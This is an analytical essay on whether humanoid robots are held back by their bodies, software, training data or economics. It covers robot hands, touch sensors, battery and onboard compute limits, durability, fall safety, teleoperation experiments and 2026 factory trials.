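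Leading robot hands now have about 20 to 22 active degrees of freedom. Xiaomi, a Chinese electronics company, studied 1,827 factory procedures and reported that hands with 17 to 21 degrees of freedom had a 15 to 38% higher rate of stable grasps than hands with 6 to 15. The benefits diminished above 23. Xiaomi makes a hand with 21 degrees of freedom, and Pei notes that the study was not a controlled academic experiment.

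A useful hand may not need to copy a human one. The last joint of a human finger largely follows the joint before it, so one motor can drive both with little loss. Pei also cites a review of 125 papers which concluded that a human-like design gives no advantage for moving an object within the hand. But scissors, keyboards and door handles suit human hands, so a very differently shaped hand may need different tools.

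Designers also have to find room for the motors. In a direct-drive hand, the motors sit in the fingers or palm, close to the joints they move. RAPID Hand has 20 motors. At the base of each finger, two of them drive a shared gear. When they turn it the same way, the finger bends, and when they turn it in opposite directions, the finger moves sideways. Direct drive makes each joint easy to control, but small motors produce modest forces and have trouble getting rid of heat.

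In a linkage hand, rods connect several joints to one motor. These hands are strong, cheap and durable, but the connected joints can't move separately. A tendon hand has its motors in the forearm, where they pull cords that bend the fingers, much as human forearm muscles do. This keeps the hand light, but the cords rub, stretch and go slack, so the same motor movement doesn't always put the finger in the same place. Some new hands use tendons for a strong grip and small motors in the palm for sideways movements.

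A robot hand can have many joints and form many grips but still be weak. Researchers often test whether a hand can form all 33 grips in a standard list, and some hands whose parts cost a few hundred dollars now can. But one hand that passes this test averages a peak fingertip force of only 2.14 newtons, about the weight of a 220-gram apple. The Wuji Hand reaches about 15 newtons at the fingertip, according to its maker, and BrainCo's Revo 3 has a grip force of 70 newtons. An adult's grip force is usually several hundred newtons.

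Pei lists a linkage hand with 6 active degrees of freedom at about $930 and Unitree's Dex5-S, with 22, at about $6,500. Pei prices the Shadow Dexterous Hand, a long-established research model, at over $100,000. Capuano, Eberlein and colleagues (2026), in *orca*, put the Shadow hand at about $60,000 and their own tendon-driven hand, with 17 degrees of freedom, at about $3,000. These prices aren't strictly comparable, because some cover only parts and others include assembly and support.

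Most industrial robots don't have jointed fingers. Brooks writes in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity* that they still usually use two parallel fingers or suction cups, because nobody has made jointed fingers that have enough force and last long enough for industrial work.

### What a robot can feel

The hairless skin of a human hand contains about 17,000 touch-sensitive nerve fibres. Different types respond to steady pressure, fine shape, stretching, slipping and vibration. When an object starts to slip, the grip tightens about 74 milliseconds later, whereas the fastest corrections based on sight take roughly 100 milliseconds. People whose fingertips have been numbed squeeze too hard and drop things, even when they can see their hands.

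No robot sensor matches human skin in detail, speed and the kinds of force it measures. Zhang and Deng compare the main types.

| Sensor | How it works | Readings a second | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera-based | A small camera films a soft gel as objects press into it | 30 to 60 | Misses fast vibration; bulky; gel wears out |
| Piezoelectric | A plastic film produces a voltage when something strains it | Thousands | Can't detect steady pressure |
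| Piezoresistive | Pressure lowers the electrical resistance of a soft material | Tens | Misses sideways force; readings depend on earlier loads |
| Magnetic | Chips measure the changing field of magnetised rubber as it bends | Hundreds | Readings drift as the rubber ages |

For example, a piezoelectric fingertip could detect when it touched a glass and the vibration if the glass began to slip, but not how hard it was holding the glass. A camera-based fingertip could measure the contact in finer detail than human skin, but it would take at most 60 pictures a second, too few to track a vibration of 300 cycles a second. A piezoresistive fingertip could measure the squeeze but not the sideways pull of the glass's weight.

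A designer can combine several types of sensor. One fluid-filled fingertip, for example, measures pressure, vibration and heat flow together, but it is expensive and its signals are hard to interpret. Even a fast sensor helps little if the policy reads it only 10 to 60 times a second.

Touch sensors have to be soft, and they are on the parts of the robot that hit things most often. Zhang and Deng note that the soft material wears out long before the electronics underneath, but they don't give a lifetime in hours. If a fingertip skin lasted for 100,000 grasps, it would wear out in less than two weeks on a warehouse robot, which by Pei's figures makes 8,000 to 10,000 grasps a day. Someone would then have to replace the skin and, if it were magnetic, calibrate the new one. For RAPID Hand, Wan and colleagues chose piezoresistive sensors, with 96 sensing points on each fingertip, partly because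 the gel in camera-based sensors degrades.

A robot may not need to cover its whole hand in sensors. Pei describes an experiment that cut the number of sensors on a Shadow hand from 92 to 21 and kept 93% of its performance. But this depends on the task, and any part of a general-purpose hand might touch the next object.

### How long can a battery last?

A robot's working time is the energy in its battery divided by the power it uses. The researchers behind *EagleVLA* (2026), a method for running robot software on small computers, tested it with a 500-watt-hour battery. *End-to-End Vision-Language-Action Policies for Autonomous Lunar Rover Docking* (2026) gives a power rating of 130 watts for Nvidia's Jetson AGX Thor, a computer for robots. Manufacturers seldom publish the average power that a whole humanoid uses at work, so the other figures in this budget are assumptions:

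- 300 watts for the motors,
- 50 watts for sensors, joint controllers and cooling, and
- 130 watts for the computer.

The total is 480 watts, so a 500-watt-hour battery would last about 62 minutes.

A ten-hour shift would take 4,800 watt-hours. Even at 200 watt-hours per kilogram, which is optimistic for a complete lithium-ion battery pack, the battery would weigh 24 kilograms. The motors would then use more power to carry it. The owner could instead change a smaller battery several times a shift, or buy a second robot to work while the first one charges.

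Very little of this energy goes into lifting things. Raising a 5-kilogram part by one metre takes about 49 joules, so 500 watt-hours could in theory lift it more than 36,000 times. In practice, a motor turns electricity into heat even when it is only holding an arm still. Gears lose energy to friction, a two-legged robot has to keep adjusting its balance, and the computer uses power even when the robot isn't moving. More efficient joints, or brakes that hold a load without electricity, might extend the working day more than a slightly better battery.

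People store energy much better than robots do. A daily diet of 2,500 kilocalories contains about 2,900 watt-hours, nearly six times as much as the 500-watt-hour battery. A kilogram of body fat stores about 9,000 watt-hours, 45 times as much as a kilogram of the optimistic battery. Muscles waste about three quarters of the energy they use, but people still have a large advantage. Robots partly make up for this because they don't get tired, and they need no sleep when someone can swap the battery.

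### The computer on board

A robot's onboard computing hardware has to respond quickly while staying within the body's limits on power, weight and heat. Many general-purpose robots use a vision-language-action model, a large neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Zhang and Deng report that these models typically take 50 to 300 milliseconds to respond, while a joint controller can make up to 1,000 corrections a second.

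The model plans movements in batches, each usually covering half a second to two seconds, so that the robot can carry out one batch while the model prepares the next. But the model receives no new observations during a batch. If someone moves a cup that the robot is reaching for, the joint controllers keep moving the robot towards the cup's old position.

*VLA-HWBench* (2026) measures these delays on a Thor. The fastest model it lists, X-VLA, took 77 milliseconds, while π0.5 and NORA-1.5 both took 405. Each response from π0.5 contained 50 movements, or one for every 8 milliseconds of computing. NORA-1.5 produced only five, or one every 81 milliseconds. The simulated robot in the test took 50 milliseconds per movement, so π0.5 could keep up but NORA-1.5 couldn't. But a robot that carried out all 50 of π0.5's movements would finish almost three seconds after the camera took the picture. It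 could react sooner by using only the first few movements, but the model would then have to run more often.

A robot's onboard computer is often limited by memory speed rather than arithmetic. According to the lunar rover paper, Thor can perform 2.5 × 10^14 FLOP/s, slightly more than an RTX 5090 and more than Byrnes's figure of 10^14 for general intelligence. But Thor reads its memory at 273 gigabytes a second, compared with 1,792 for the RTX 5090. For the paper's model, the shortest possible delay would be about 340 milliseconds on Thor and 108 on the RTX 5090. The RTX 5090 draws up to 575 watts, though, which would drain a 500-watt-hour battery in 52 minutes even if nothing else used power.

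Better software could remove part of this delay. *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (2026) gives a delay of 53 milliseconds for π0, an earlier relative of π0.5, on a Thor. That is about an eighth of what *VLA-HWBench* measured for π0.5, although the models and test conditions differ. On the older Jetson Orin, π0.5 took about 1.4 seconds to respond. The *EagleVLA* method raised the control rate on the Orin 14.7-fold over unoptimised code, partly by running the small part of the model, which produces movements, several times for each run of the large part.

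In *Enabling the Robotic Revolution*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) conclude that smooth, responsive humanoid dexterity needs substantially more computing power, memory speed and energy efficiency than current robot computers provide. Optimised software may let these computers run today's models adequately, but developers are likely to use some of the freed computing capacity to run larger models.

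Another option is to run the model on a server in the same building. *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories* (2026) compares a Thor on the robot with powerful graphics cards connected to it over Wi-Fi. The server cut the delay by up to a factor of three, even counting the time to send data. One server can also run models for several robots.

The same paper cites a finding that on-board computing can shorten battery life by up to 45%. The computer would have to use 45% of the robot's power to do that, which is plausible for a machine with small motors. In the budget above, moving the model to a server would extend the working time from 62 to 86 minutes, so the on-board computer shortens it by 27%.

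A robot that uses a server depends on its radio link. If the link fails, the robot soon runs out of planned movements and has to stop safely on its own. A wheeled robot can usually stand still, but a two-legged one has to keep balancing. The robot's onboard computer therefore has to handle balance and reflexes, while a server can do the slower planning. This arrangement suits a factory with good Wi-Fi better than a private home or a building site.

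### How long do the bodies last?

The best-known trial of a humanoid in a car factory took place at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Most of the evidence comes from the robot's manufacturer, Figure, in *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*. The company's Figure 02 model picked up sheet-metal parts and placed them on a welding fixture to within 5 millimetres. In 11 months it ran for more than 1,250 hours, loaded over 90,000 parts and contributed to more than 30,000 cars. Assembly Magazine's *Humanoid Robots Complete Trial Project at BMW Assembly Plant* (2025) adds that two robots shared this work. One full-time worker, at 2,000 hours a year, would work 1,250 hours in seven and a half months.

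Figure reports "minimal hardware failures" but doesn't say how many. The forearm failed most often. It fit three degrees of freedom into a small space and was hard to cool. It also contained a circuit board that passed signals between the main computer and the wrist motors. In the next model, Figure 03, the company removed this board and the moving cables and connected the wrist controllers directly to the main computer.

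Figure set a target of placing all three parts correctly in more than 99% of cycles, with no human interventions in a shift, but its account doesn't give the results. At three parts a cycle, 90,000 parts make 30,000 cycles. At the required 84 seconds each, those would take 700 hours, but the robots ran for 1,250 hours, or about 150 seconds a cycle. The extra time could include waiting for the production line, testing or breakdowns, but Figure doesn't say.

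BMW Group gives almost the same totals and calls the trial a success. It says movements learned in the laboratory transferred to the factory faster than expected. But BMW was a partner in the trial, so its account isn't an independent check, and the company doesn't publish a failure rate either.

The Kuavo robots at the bearing factory have a similar record. According to City News Service, about a dozen of them accumulated around 1,000 hours in a year and produced over 60,000 parts, with a success rate above 98%. At 35 to 40 seconds a part, that output would take roughly 600 to 700 hours, so the 1,000 hours must be the total for all the robots, or about 80 hours each. A 98% success rate would mean one failure in 50 attempts, or about one every half hour of continuous use. That may be acceptable if the robot can try again, but not if each failure stops the production line.

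Hands may wear out before the rest of the body. Pei reports that leading hands are rated for 300,000 to 500,000 grasps. A hand making 8,000 to 10,000 grasps a day would reach its rated limit in one to two months. Pei warns against treating this as a replacement schedule, because manufacturers use different loads and definitions of failure. Companies that install robots report that some popular hands fail after about 50 grasps of a 5-kilogram object.

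Laboratory tests are usually much gentler. Capuano and colleagues opened and closed their robot hand about 3,500 times in five hours without a failure, but it gripped nothing. A warehouse robot would make that many grasps in less than half a day. Pei thinks industrial use will require hands that last a million cycles at a stated load and that workers can replace quickly. A warehouse robot would reach a million cycles in only 100 to 125 days. A human hand lasts for decades under such use because skin and tendons repair themselves.

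The cost of a robot's work also depends on its durability. *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi*, an article on the Czech news site Centrum.cz, cites a NEXERY study that prices a humanoid system at 2.2 to 4.9 million Czech crowns, roughly $100,000 to $230,000. A $150,000 robot that worked for 10,000 hours would cost $15 an hour before repairs and electricity. If it lasted only 1,250 hours, it would cost $120 an hour. An H100 chip costs about 95 cents an hour over three years, so the body could cost far more than the computing that controls it.

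### What happens when a large robot falls?

A general-purpose body has to work near people. Brooks argues that full-sized two-legged robots aren't yet safe enough to do so, and advises people to stay at least 3 metres away from one that is walking. People have springy legs whose tendons store energy from one step to the next, while most current humanoids are stiff and balance with powerful motors. If one starts to topple, its motors put a lot of energy into the legs to recover. If it falls anyway, the legs can swing fast and hit whatever is nearby.

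Videos of people standing beside small humanoids don't show that larger ones are safe. A robot twice as tall, with the same proportions and materials, has eight times the mass (2 × 2 × 2). Brooks concludes that its motors have to supply at least eight times as much energy. The difference is even larger in a fall, because the mass also drops twice as far.

Take a 60-kilogram robot whose centre of mass is 90 centimetres above the floor. If it collapses, it releases up to

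60 kg × 9.8 m/s² × 0.9 m ≈ 530 joules,

slightly more than a 25-kilogram sack of cement falling 2 metres. A half-sized copy would weigh 7.5 kilograms and release 33 joules, a sixteenth as much. These figures leave out the energy from the motors.

An emergency stop makes most factory machines safer by cutting their power, but a two-legged robot without power falls over. Better balancing software can make falls rarer, but it doesn't reduce the energy each fall releases.

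One answer is to replace the legs with wheels. A wide, heavy base on wheels can stay upright without power when the robot stands still. Brooks expects wheels to become common on machines that people will still call humanoids. His company makes wheeled warehouse robots, so he has a commercial interest in this prediction, but that does not change the physics of falling. BMW has chosen a wheeled robot, Hexagon's AEON, for its next trial, in Leipzig. Wheels work well on flat factory floors, but a wheeled robot has trouble with stairs and ladders, and it can still tip over if it lifts something heavy too far from its base.

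The robot could also be lighter. Halving its mass without changing its height halves the energy of a fall, but leaves it less weight to balance a load. A 30-kilogram robot holding a 20-kilogram box in front of it would have to lean back a long way or spread its feet. Making the robot shorter reduces fall energy faster, but also reduces its reach.

Factories can also keep robots and people apart. Centrum.cz describes the robots' work area at Spartanburg as guarded and prepared for their task. BMW concluded from the trial that humanoids can work safely, but a trial in a guarded area is poor evidence that they would be safe in a crowded corridor. Separation also removes much of the reason for a human-like body because, as Brooks points out, a company could install a specialised machine if nobody else needs to be in the room. Some jobs also make separation impossible, such as helping an elderly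 person out of bed, where the robot has to touch the person.

### Robots at work in 2026

The robots in the table are at different stages, from regular factory work to planned deployments. In the largest plan, the logistics company GXO could use up to 1,000 of Apptronik's Apollo robots over four years, but only if trials succeed (Robotics & Automation News, *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots*, 2026). An asterisk marks figures from a manufacturer or its customer that have not been independently checked.

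| Robot and maker | Work in 2026 | Reported figures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuavo, Leju Robotics | Loading parts at a bearing factory in China | About 1,000 hours in total*; over 60,000 parts*; success rate above 98%*; 35 to 40 seconds a part* | City News Service |
| AEON, Hexagon | Battery assembly and component production at BMW in Leipzig, with the main trial planned from summer 2026 | Moves on wheels; takes different hands, grippers and scanners*; no operating hours given before the main trial | BMW Group |
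| Apollo, Apptronik | Trials moving materials at Mercedes-Benz in Berlin; planned warehouse work at GXO | Up to 1,000 robots over four years, a plan that depends on trials | Centrum.cz; Robotics & Automation News |
| Figure 03, Figure | BMW and Figure are considering further uses | About 20 degrees of freedom in the hand*; fingertips detect a force of about 3 grams* | BMW Group; Pei |

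## Are today's robots held back by their bodies or by their software?

The humanoids at BMW and the Chinese bearing factory do one or two simple jobs in workspaces that people have prepared for them. To find out why robots don't do more, an experimenter can switch off the software and have a person control the robot remotely, which is called teleoperation. If the person can make the robot do a job that its software can't, the software is limiting the robot.

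### The argument from remote control

Byrnes, who argued that a gaming PC could run a general-intelligence program, also thinks that robots are held back mainly by their software. Existing robots can fold sheets, move boxes and get around cluttered rooms when people steer them. These robots aren't very expensive compared with a human salary, even though companies build few of them. He imagines a program that is cheap to run and steers a robot as well as an ordinary person could steer the same robot, with the same sensors, hours of practice and common sense. He thinks such a program would immediately make building robots wildly profitable, and that the world would have billions of them within a few years.

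In October 2024, Tesla's Optimus humanoids served drinks at a company event. According to Understanding AI (2026), a newsletter whose reporter has interviewed many roboticists, it is pretty clear that people were controlling them. If so, the robots' bodies were good enough to serve drinks but their software wasn't.

When a robot completes a task under remote control, it shows that its motors and joints can do that task, at least at the operator's speed. It shows less about the robot's sensors, because an operator standing nearby can watch with their own eyes. It also doesn't show how long the robot can keep working. In 2025, researchers at Stanford and Simon Fraser University built TWIST, a system in which a humanoid copies the operator's posture. It worked well, but the motors tended to overheat after 5 to 10 minutes, and a robot that ran for too long would shut down and collapse. This was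 a limit of the body, since a person was already making all the decisions. Unitree's G1, one of the most common humanoids, has a similar problem. According to an analyst cited by Understanding AI, operators now get 5 to 15 minutes of work out of it, followed by 10 minutes of rest.

Failures under remote control are harder to interpret. The hand may be too weak, or the operator may be unable to feel what it is holding, the system may misread the operator's fingers, or the video may arrive late. Experimenters can separate these causes by keeping the same robot and changing the controls, since a success would then show that the body was capable of the task.

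### How well do people work through robot hands?

The most direct test has a person and a learned policy do the same tasks with the same robot. *FingerViP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this with a robot arm and a five-fingered hand inspired by RAPID Hand, with a small camera added to each fingertip. A headset tracked the operator's hand, and the robot copied its movements. Each task had 37 to 55 trials.

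| Task | Operator | Policy with fingertip cameras | Policy with two ordinary cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press a button inside a narrow box | 100% | 74% | 21% |
| Pull a foam stick off a flimsy support | 92% | 76% | 46% |
| Take an object from behind a curtain | 96% | 90% | 68% |
| Open a cabinet and take an object out | 98% | 84% | 71% |
| Average | 96.5% | 80.8% | 51.6% |

Zhang and colleagues attribute some of the operator's failures to unstable hand tracking, delay and network problems. The hand could evidently do nearly everything the tasks required, so the 16-point gap between the operator and the best policy is mainly due to software.

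The last column complicates this. With one camera overlooking the workspace and another on the wrist, the policy was 45 points behind the operator. Adding cameras to the fingertips recovered 29 of those points without any change to the motors. A robot body that is good enough for a human operator may therefore lack sensors that a policy needs.

The policy also performed worse in unfamiliar conditions. In the button task, it succeeded in 17 of 18 trials when only the position of the box varied. When the researchers changed the colour, shape or illumination of the button, the room lighting or the box itself, it succeeded in 14 of 24. The operator pressed the button every time. Across all four tasks, the policy's success rate fell from 88% when only positions varied to 77% under the other changes. One of its failures, however, came from the body. A slippery juice bottle often slid out of the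 robot's hand, while a similar bottle with a rough surface didn't, which suggests that the fingers had too little grip.

People controlling robot arms remotely can succeed at everyday tasks almost as often as people using their bare hands, but they work much more slowly. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Aware Bimanual Teleoperation via Conservative Value Guided Assistance*, timed people doing ten tasks by hand and by remote control of a pair of robot arms, with 40 trials per task for each method. The best remote-control system succeeded in 394 of 400 trials, compared with 397 by hand, but took 3.7 to 9.2 times as long, depending on the task. With that system, taking a pen from a holder, pulling off the cap and putting the pen down took 31 seconds, compared with 7 by hand, and folding a towel took 157 seconds, compared with 22 by hand.

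Zhou and colleagues also tested a virtual-reality system with the same robot arms. It failed in 91 of 400 trials, compared with 6 for the best system, and was slower on every task. Since the arms were the same, they can't have caused most of those 91 failures. The best system had used 500 recordings, including failed attempts, to learn which movements tend to go wrong. When the operator started to make one of those movements, the system made the control arm in their hand harder to move that way.

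Operators don't need much practice to do simple tasks with a robot. In *TeleDex*, Rayyan, Gilles and Cui (2026) attached an iPhone to people's wrists to track their hands. After two minutes of practice, all seven people new to the system moved several objects back and forth, pressed marked piano keys, and opened an egg carton and took out what was inside. They took about three times as long as a person working by hand. The gap would be larger at normal speed, because that person was working at a pace suited to demonstrating the task.

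The arms may be slow, or the operators may be moving carefully because they can't feel anything. *DexTeleop-0* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for the second explanation. Five novices and two experienced operators controlled robot hands with force sensors in the fingertips, but they received none of the sensor readings and had to judge every contact by sight. One task was to pick up a gear and fit it into place. Novices fitted it in 12% of attempts and experienced operators in 10%, so experience made no visible difference.

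The researchers then let the robot adjust its own fingers 30 times a second in response to the forces on them, while the operator still decided where the hand went. Novices now fitted the gear in 44% of attempts and experienced operators in 90%. In a similar task with a peg, success rose from 28% to 52% for novices and from 20% to 80% for experienced operators. The experienced operators made only ten attempts at each task with each method, but their rise from one success to nine with the gear is hard to explain by luck. The robot's fingers had been capable of fitting the gear all along, but they needed to respond quickly to touch, and the operators couldn't make them do that without feeling the contact.

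Zhu, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *ViHaTeleop*, tried to give the operator a sense of touch instead. Nine people wore rings on three fingers that vibrated more strongly as the robot's fingertips pressed harder. Each person attempted six tasks, two with a real robot and four in simulation, doing each task five times with the vibration and five times without. The vibration raised success rates on all six tasks, by 2.2 to 15.6 percentage points, although none of the increases was statistically significant by itself. Success at moving an egg into a bowl rose from 67% to 80%, but success at picking up a potato chip rose only from 47% to 49%. People also took longer with the vibration on four of the six tasks.

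The vibration helped much less than Liu's automatic corrections did, though the comparison is loose because the robots and tasks differed. A buzz conveys only roughly how hard a finger is pressing, and the operator needs time to notice it and react, a delay that a robot avoids when it corrects its own grip.

### What can robots do by themselves?

In *Where Autonomy Works*, Rivière and Denain (2026) evaluated robots for Epoch AI on industrial, household and navigation tasks. They considered reliability, speed, cost and how well abilities transfer to new conditions, because a robot that performs a task in a demonstration may still fail at it in regular use. These criteria help in judging the newest laboratory results, which often reach the public as videos.

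Some of those videos show robots with remarkable athletic ability. In August 2026 a robot in Beijing ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds, faster than any person ever has. But running and dancing are easier to control than most work because, as one robotics executive told Understanding AI, "the floor doesn't do anything." A pillow, a bag of crisps and a glass of water each behave differently when a robot picks them up, and its software has to predict how.

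In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published a "Humanoid Olympics" of 15 tasks, most of them trivial for an eight-year-old. They included opening doors, peeling an orange and making a peanut butter sandwich. Three and a half months later, the company Physical Intelligence showed a robot doing ten of them. According to Understanding AI, the robot succeeded in 52% of attempts and took 4 to 10 times as long as a person on almost all the tasks.

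That is about as slow as Zhou's remote operators. Similar speeds are not surprising, even though the tasks and robots were different, because Physical Intelligence trained its robot by having people steer it through each task repeatedly, and a policy that copies slow operators will also be slow. The policy was much less reliable than Zhang's and Zhou's operators, who succeeded in more than 96% of trials with the best equipment. Liu's and Zhu's operators failed more often, though, even with help from touch sensors. The demonstrations show that Physical Intelligence's robot was physically able to do the tasks, so the software is probably the main reason for the failures, while some of the slowness probably comes from the body and the controls.

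Holson published a harder set of tasks in January 2026, including making a bed, hammering a nail and catching an egg without breaking it. More than seven months later, Understanding AI had found no company that claimed to have solved any of them.

Robots also have trouble applying what they have learned to new objects. In May 2026, Understanding AI's reporter watched a robot from the Chinese company Galbot take boxes of medicine off a shelf and drop them into a chute. Each box took about 40 seconds, although Galbot said newer installations were twice as fast. Galbot had to train the robot to pick up each new item the warehouse stocked, which the company said took five minutes. The head of another company, Generalist, considers changes of background basically "solved", at least for his own robots. He is less confident that a robot trained to put a lunchbox into a backpack with a zip could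 do the same with a backpack that has buckles.

Long jobs are harder still. If a job has 50 steps and a robot succeeds at each one 98% of the time, it will finish without an error only 36% of the time. For a 95% chance of finishing, it would have to succeed at 99.9% of steps. The robot also needs a record of what it has already done. Physical Intelligence's latest model has a memory of up to 15 minutes, which it keeps by turning its observations into text, but assembling kitchen cabinets takes hours.

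Some robotics companies expect general-purpose AI models to handle the planning. Anthropic tested such models on robot arms and found that they do far better supervising a trained vision-language-action model than controlling the arm directly. Even the best supervisors slightly lowered that model's overall performance, though they helped with tasks it couldn't do alone. Reasoning well evidently doesn't give a model motor skills, so better robot software has to include the ones that today's general-purpose models lack.

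Homes combine all these difficulties. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) takes the 88% figure in its title from the AI Index, Stanford University's annual survey of AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes AI's move into physical spaces as still early. A failure rate alone can't show whether the robots' bodies or their software are to blame. To find out, a person would have to steer the same robots through the same tasks.

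A couple of companies say they will start putting robots into homes by the end of 2026. Understanding AI expects these trials to be limited, and some to depend heavily on remote operators. A company that relies on remote operators is treating the robot's body as ready before its software. But the body may not be ready for every home either. 1X, one of the companies, made its robot light and yielding so that it does less harm if it falls, yet it will exclude families with young children from its tests.

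### Does dexterity depend on touch?

Brooks argues that today's humanoids won't learn to be dexterous however much companies spend on training them, because neither the robots nor their training data capture touch. He describes two films from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, with her fingertips numbed by an anaesthetic, she fumbles in the box, fails to pick up a match that has fallen on the table, and takes four times as long to light one, even though she can still feel with the rest of her hand and sense the forces in her muscles.

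Companies hope that robots will learn dexterity from large amounts of data, as AI systems learned to recognise speech and images and to write. Brooks replies that engineers in those fields already knew how to record what mattered. For example, speech recognition programs divide sound into frequency bands, using methods telephone engineers developed to keep speech intelligible over a wire. Cameras preserve what a human viewer needs, and writing preserves language for readers far away. Nobody has a comparable way to record touch, store it and play it back. When Brooks wrote in 2025, Figure and Tesla were both planning to train their humanoids mainly from video, which shows how a person's hands move but not how hard they press.

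He also suspects that robots are learning the wrong kind of thing, because a policy usually maps the latest sensor readings directly to the next movement, whereas people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it. He concluded that the first profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity were more than ten years away.

Physical Intelligence's results count against the strongest version of this argument. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, Holson said he had expected robots to need force sensors to insert a key and spread peanut butter. The company's robots, which have no force sensors, did both using cameras and more demonstrations, and Holson admitted that he had "wildly underestimated" what vision could do. Brooks had earlier quoted Holson's list of the limits of robot training and endorsed it completely.

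A weaker version of Brooks's argument still holds, because a robot that works slowly and fails about half the time isn't dexterous. Touch also improves some policies. When Zhang and colleagues stopped giving their policy readings of the electric current in each finger's motors, which roughly indicate how hard the finger is pushing, its average success fell from 81% to below 70%. Zhu and colleagues trained policies in simulation with and without touch. Touch raised success from 10% to 27% at putting a peg in a hole and from 27% to 36% at stacking cubes, but made almost no difference to placing fruit in a basket (9% compared with 11%). Touch seems to help most when parts have to fit together and least when the main difficulty is finding the object.

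The match experiment may also help explain why remote operators are slow. The woman's brain and hand were normal, yet losing the feeling in her fingertips made her four times slower. Remote operators feel little or nothing through the robot, and they are roughly four to nine times slower than people working by hand. Missing touch could account for much of that difference, although two films of one person are weak evidence.

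She did eventually light the match, and remote operators often succeed too. But she and the operators had all spent their lives learning to handle objects with a full sense of touch. Touch may therefore matter more for learning a skill than for using it. If so, Brooks could be right that current training leaves out something essential, and Byrnes could also be right that today's robot bodies would be good enough for software that already had the skill.

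### The shortage of training data

Developers of language models could start from text that people had already written. Rayyan and colleagues point out that robotics has no comparable collection of recorded physical work. They also cite evidence that robots which learn by imitation improve predictably with more demonstrations.

The gap looks enormous when we measure it in hours. Suppose a language model trains on 10 trillion words. A person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need about 76,000 years to read them, and 10,000 robots working day and night would need almost eight years to record that many hours. The 1,012 demonstrations that Zhang and colleagues collected add up to about two and a half hours. Physical Intelligence used 176 demonstrations, totaling about eight hours, to teach its robot to turn a sock inside out.

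Robots need more varied data, and neither hours nor bytes measure variety well. The gap between robot data and text almost disappears when measured in bytes. Ten trillion words take up roughly 60 terabytes, and Understanding AI says a robot's sensors can produce up to a terabyte a day, so a single robot could record that much in two months. But most of the recording would show the same few objects in the same room.

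Developers could try to cover the variety one task at a time. Eight hours of demonstrations for each of 10,000 tasks would take 80,000 hours, or a year's work for 40 full-time operators, which a large company could easily pay for. But eight hours of demonstrations don't yet produce a reliable robot, and a backpack with buckles may count as a different task from one with a zip.

Some researchers are making demonstrations cheaper to collect. Zhu's equipment costs $550, and Rayyan's system needs only a phone and some 3D-printed parts. Others record people working without a robot. Tesla has had workers wear cameras while they fold clothes and pick things up, which produces a lot of video but no measurements of force. People can also use a handheld robot-style gripper, but Rayyan and colleagues note that these recordings don't fully reflect what a real robot can do. Brooks is more hopeful about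 a device from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), in which a person's gloved hand moves a robot hand mounted about 10 centimetres away. The robot hand's sensors record touch while the wearer feels some of the force through their finger joints.

Another approach is to develop software that can learn from fewer examples. In August 2026 Generalist announced that its latest model could do a new task after one human demonstration. Soon afterwards, another company, Skild AI, said its model could learn tasks lasting up to ten minutes from one video. These are the companies' own claims. If they prove true in ordinary homes and warehouses, the shortage of data will matter much less.

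Robot training data is scarce partly because robots have so many different bodies. According to Rayyan and colleagues, even leading open models need new demonstrations when they are moved to a different robot. Unlike text, which stays equally useful when a company buys new chips, recordings from one robot hand may be less useful for the next.

It is also a shortcoming of the algorithms. Rayyan's volunteers needed two minutes to get used to an unfamiliar robot, so an algorithm that learned as people do wouldn't need thousands of years of recordings. Byrnes's imaginary program has to match a person after the same amount of practice, so it must already have most of a person's ability to learn and a lifetime's knowledge of objects. His argument gives good reason to think such software would be enough for many tasks, but not that anyone is close to writing it.

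### Would the robots pay for themselves?

Some people think robots are held back by a poor return on investment rather than by their bodies or software. For many jobs, a person is still much cheaper. This explains why remotely operated robots aren't common even though they are so capable. The owner has to pay for both the robot and its operator, who works several times more slowly than they would by hand. That can make sense in places too dangerous for people, or when the company wants recordings of the work, but it seldom makes sense for jobs like folding towels.

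Software that replaced the operator would save the operator's wage, but the robot might still be slow. The $150,000 robot in the earlier example costs $15 an hour over a life of 10,000 hours. If it takes four times as long as a person, it costs $60 to do an hour of human work, before repairs, electricity and installation. To compete with a worker who costs $25 an hour, it would have to cost about $6 an hour, which means lasting 24,000 hours at the same price or selling for about $62,000.

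So Byrnes's program wouldn't necessarily make today's robots wildly profitable at ordinary wages. It would if the robots also became faster, cheaper or longer-lasting. That is plausible, since operators may get quicker with practice and manufacturers can usually cut prices as they make more.

Understanding AI reports that a robot's purchase price has historically been well under half the total cost of putting it to work, and that each installation usually requires a lot of setup and training. Better software could reduce the cost of setup and training, because a robot that could learn a new job from a short explanation wouldn't need weeks of adjustment by engineers. Return on investment depends on how slow, fragile and expensive the body is and on how much human help the software needs, so it isn't a separate limit from bodies and software.

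Giving a program another ability costs almost nothing per copy, but an extra joint adds to the price of every robot and is another part that can break. A machine built for one job will therefore usually do it more cheaply than a general-purpose robot. According to Understanding AI, conventional machines already do most of the tasks that justify a large one-time effort. The jobs left for general-purpose robots are mostly small and varied, so they don't justify much setup, and they require an ability to adapt that robot software lacks.

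The limit that matters most depends on the task. The table gives a judgment for each type, based on the evidence so far.

| Type of task | Evidence | Main limit now |
|---|---|---|
| Loading one known part in a prepared workspace | Kuavo humanoids succeed more than 98% of the time but are slower than fixed arms, according to City News Service | Return on investment |
| Picking varied goods from shelves | Galbot's robot needs training for each new item (Understanding AI) | Software and training data |
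| Reaching into boxes, cabinets and other hidden spaces | An operator averages 96.5% and the best policy 80.8%, or 51.6% without fingertip cameras (Zhang and colleagues) | Software, and sensors that suit it |
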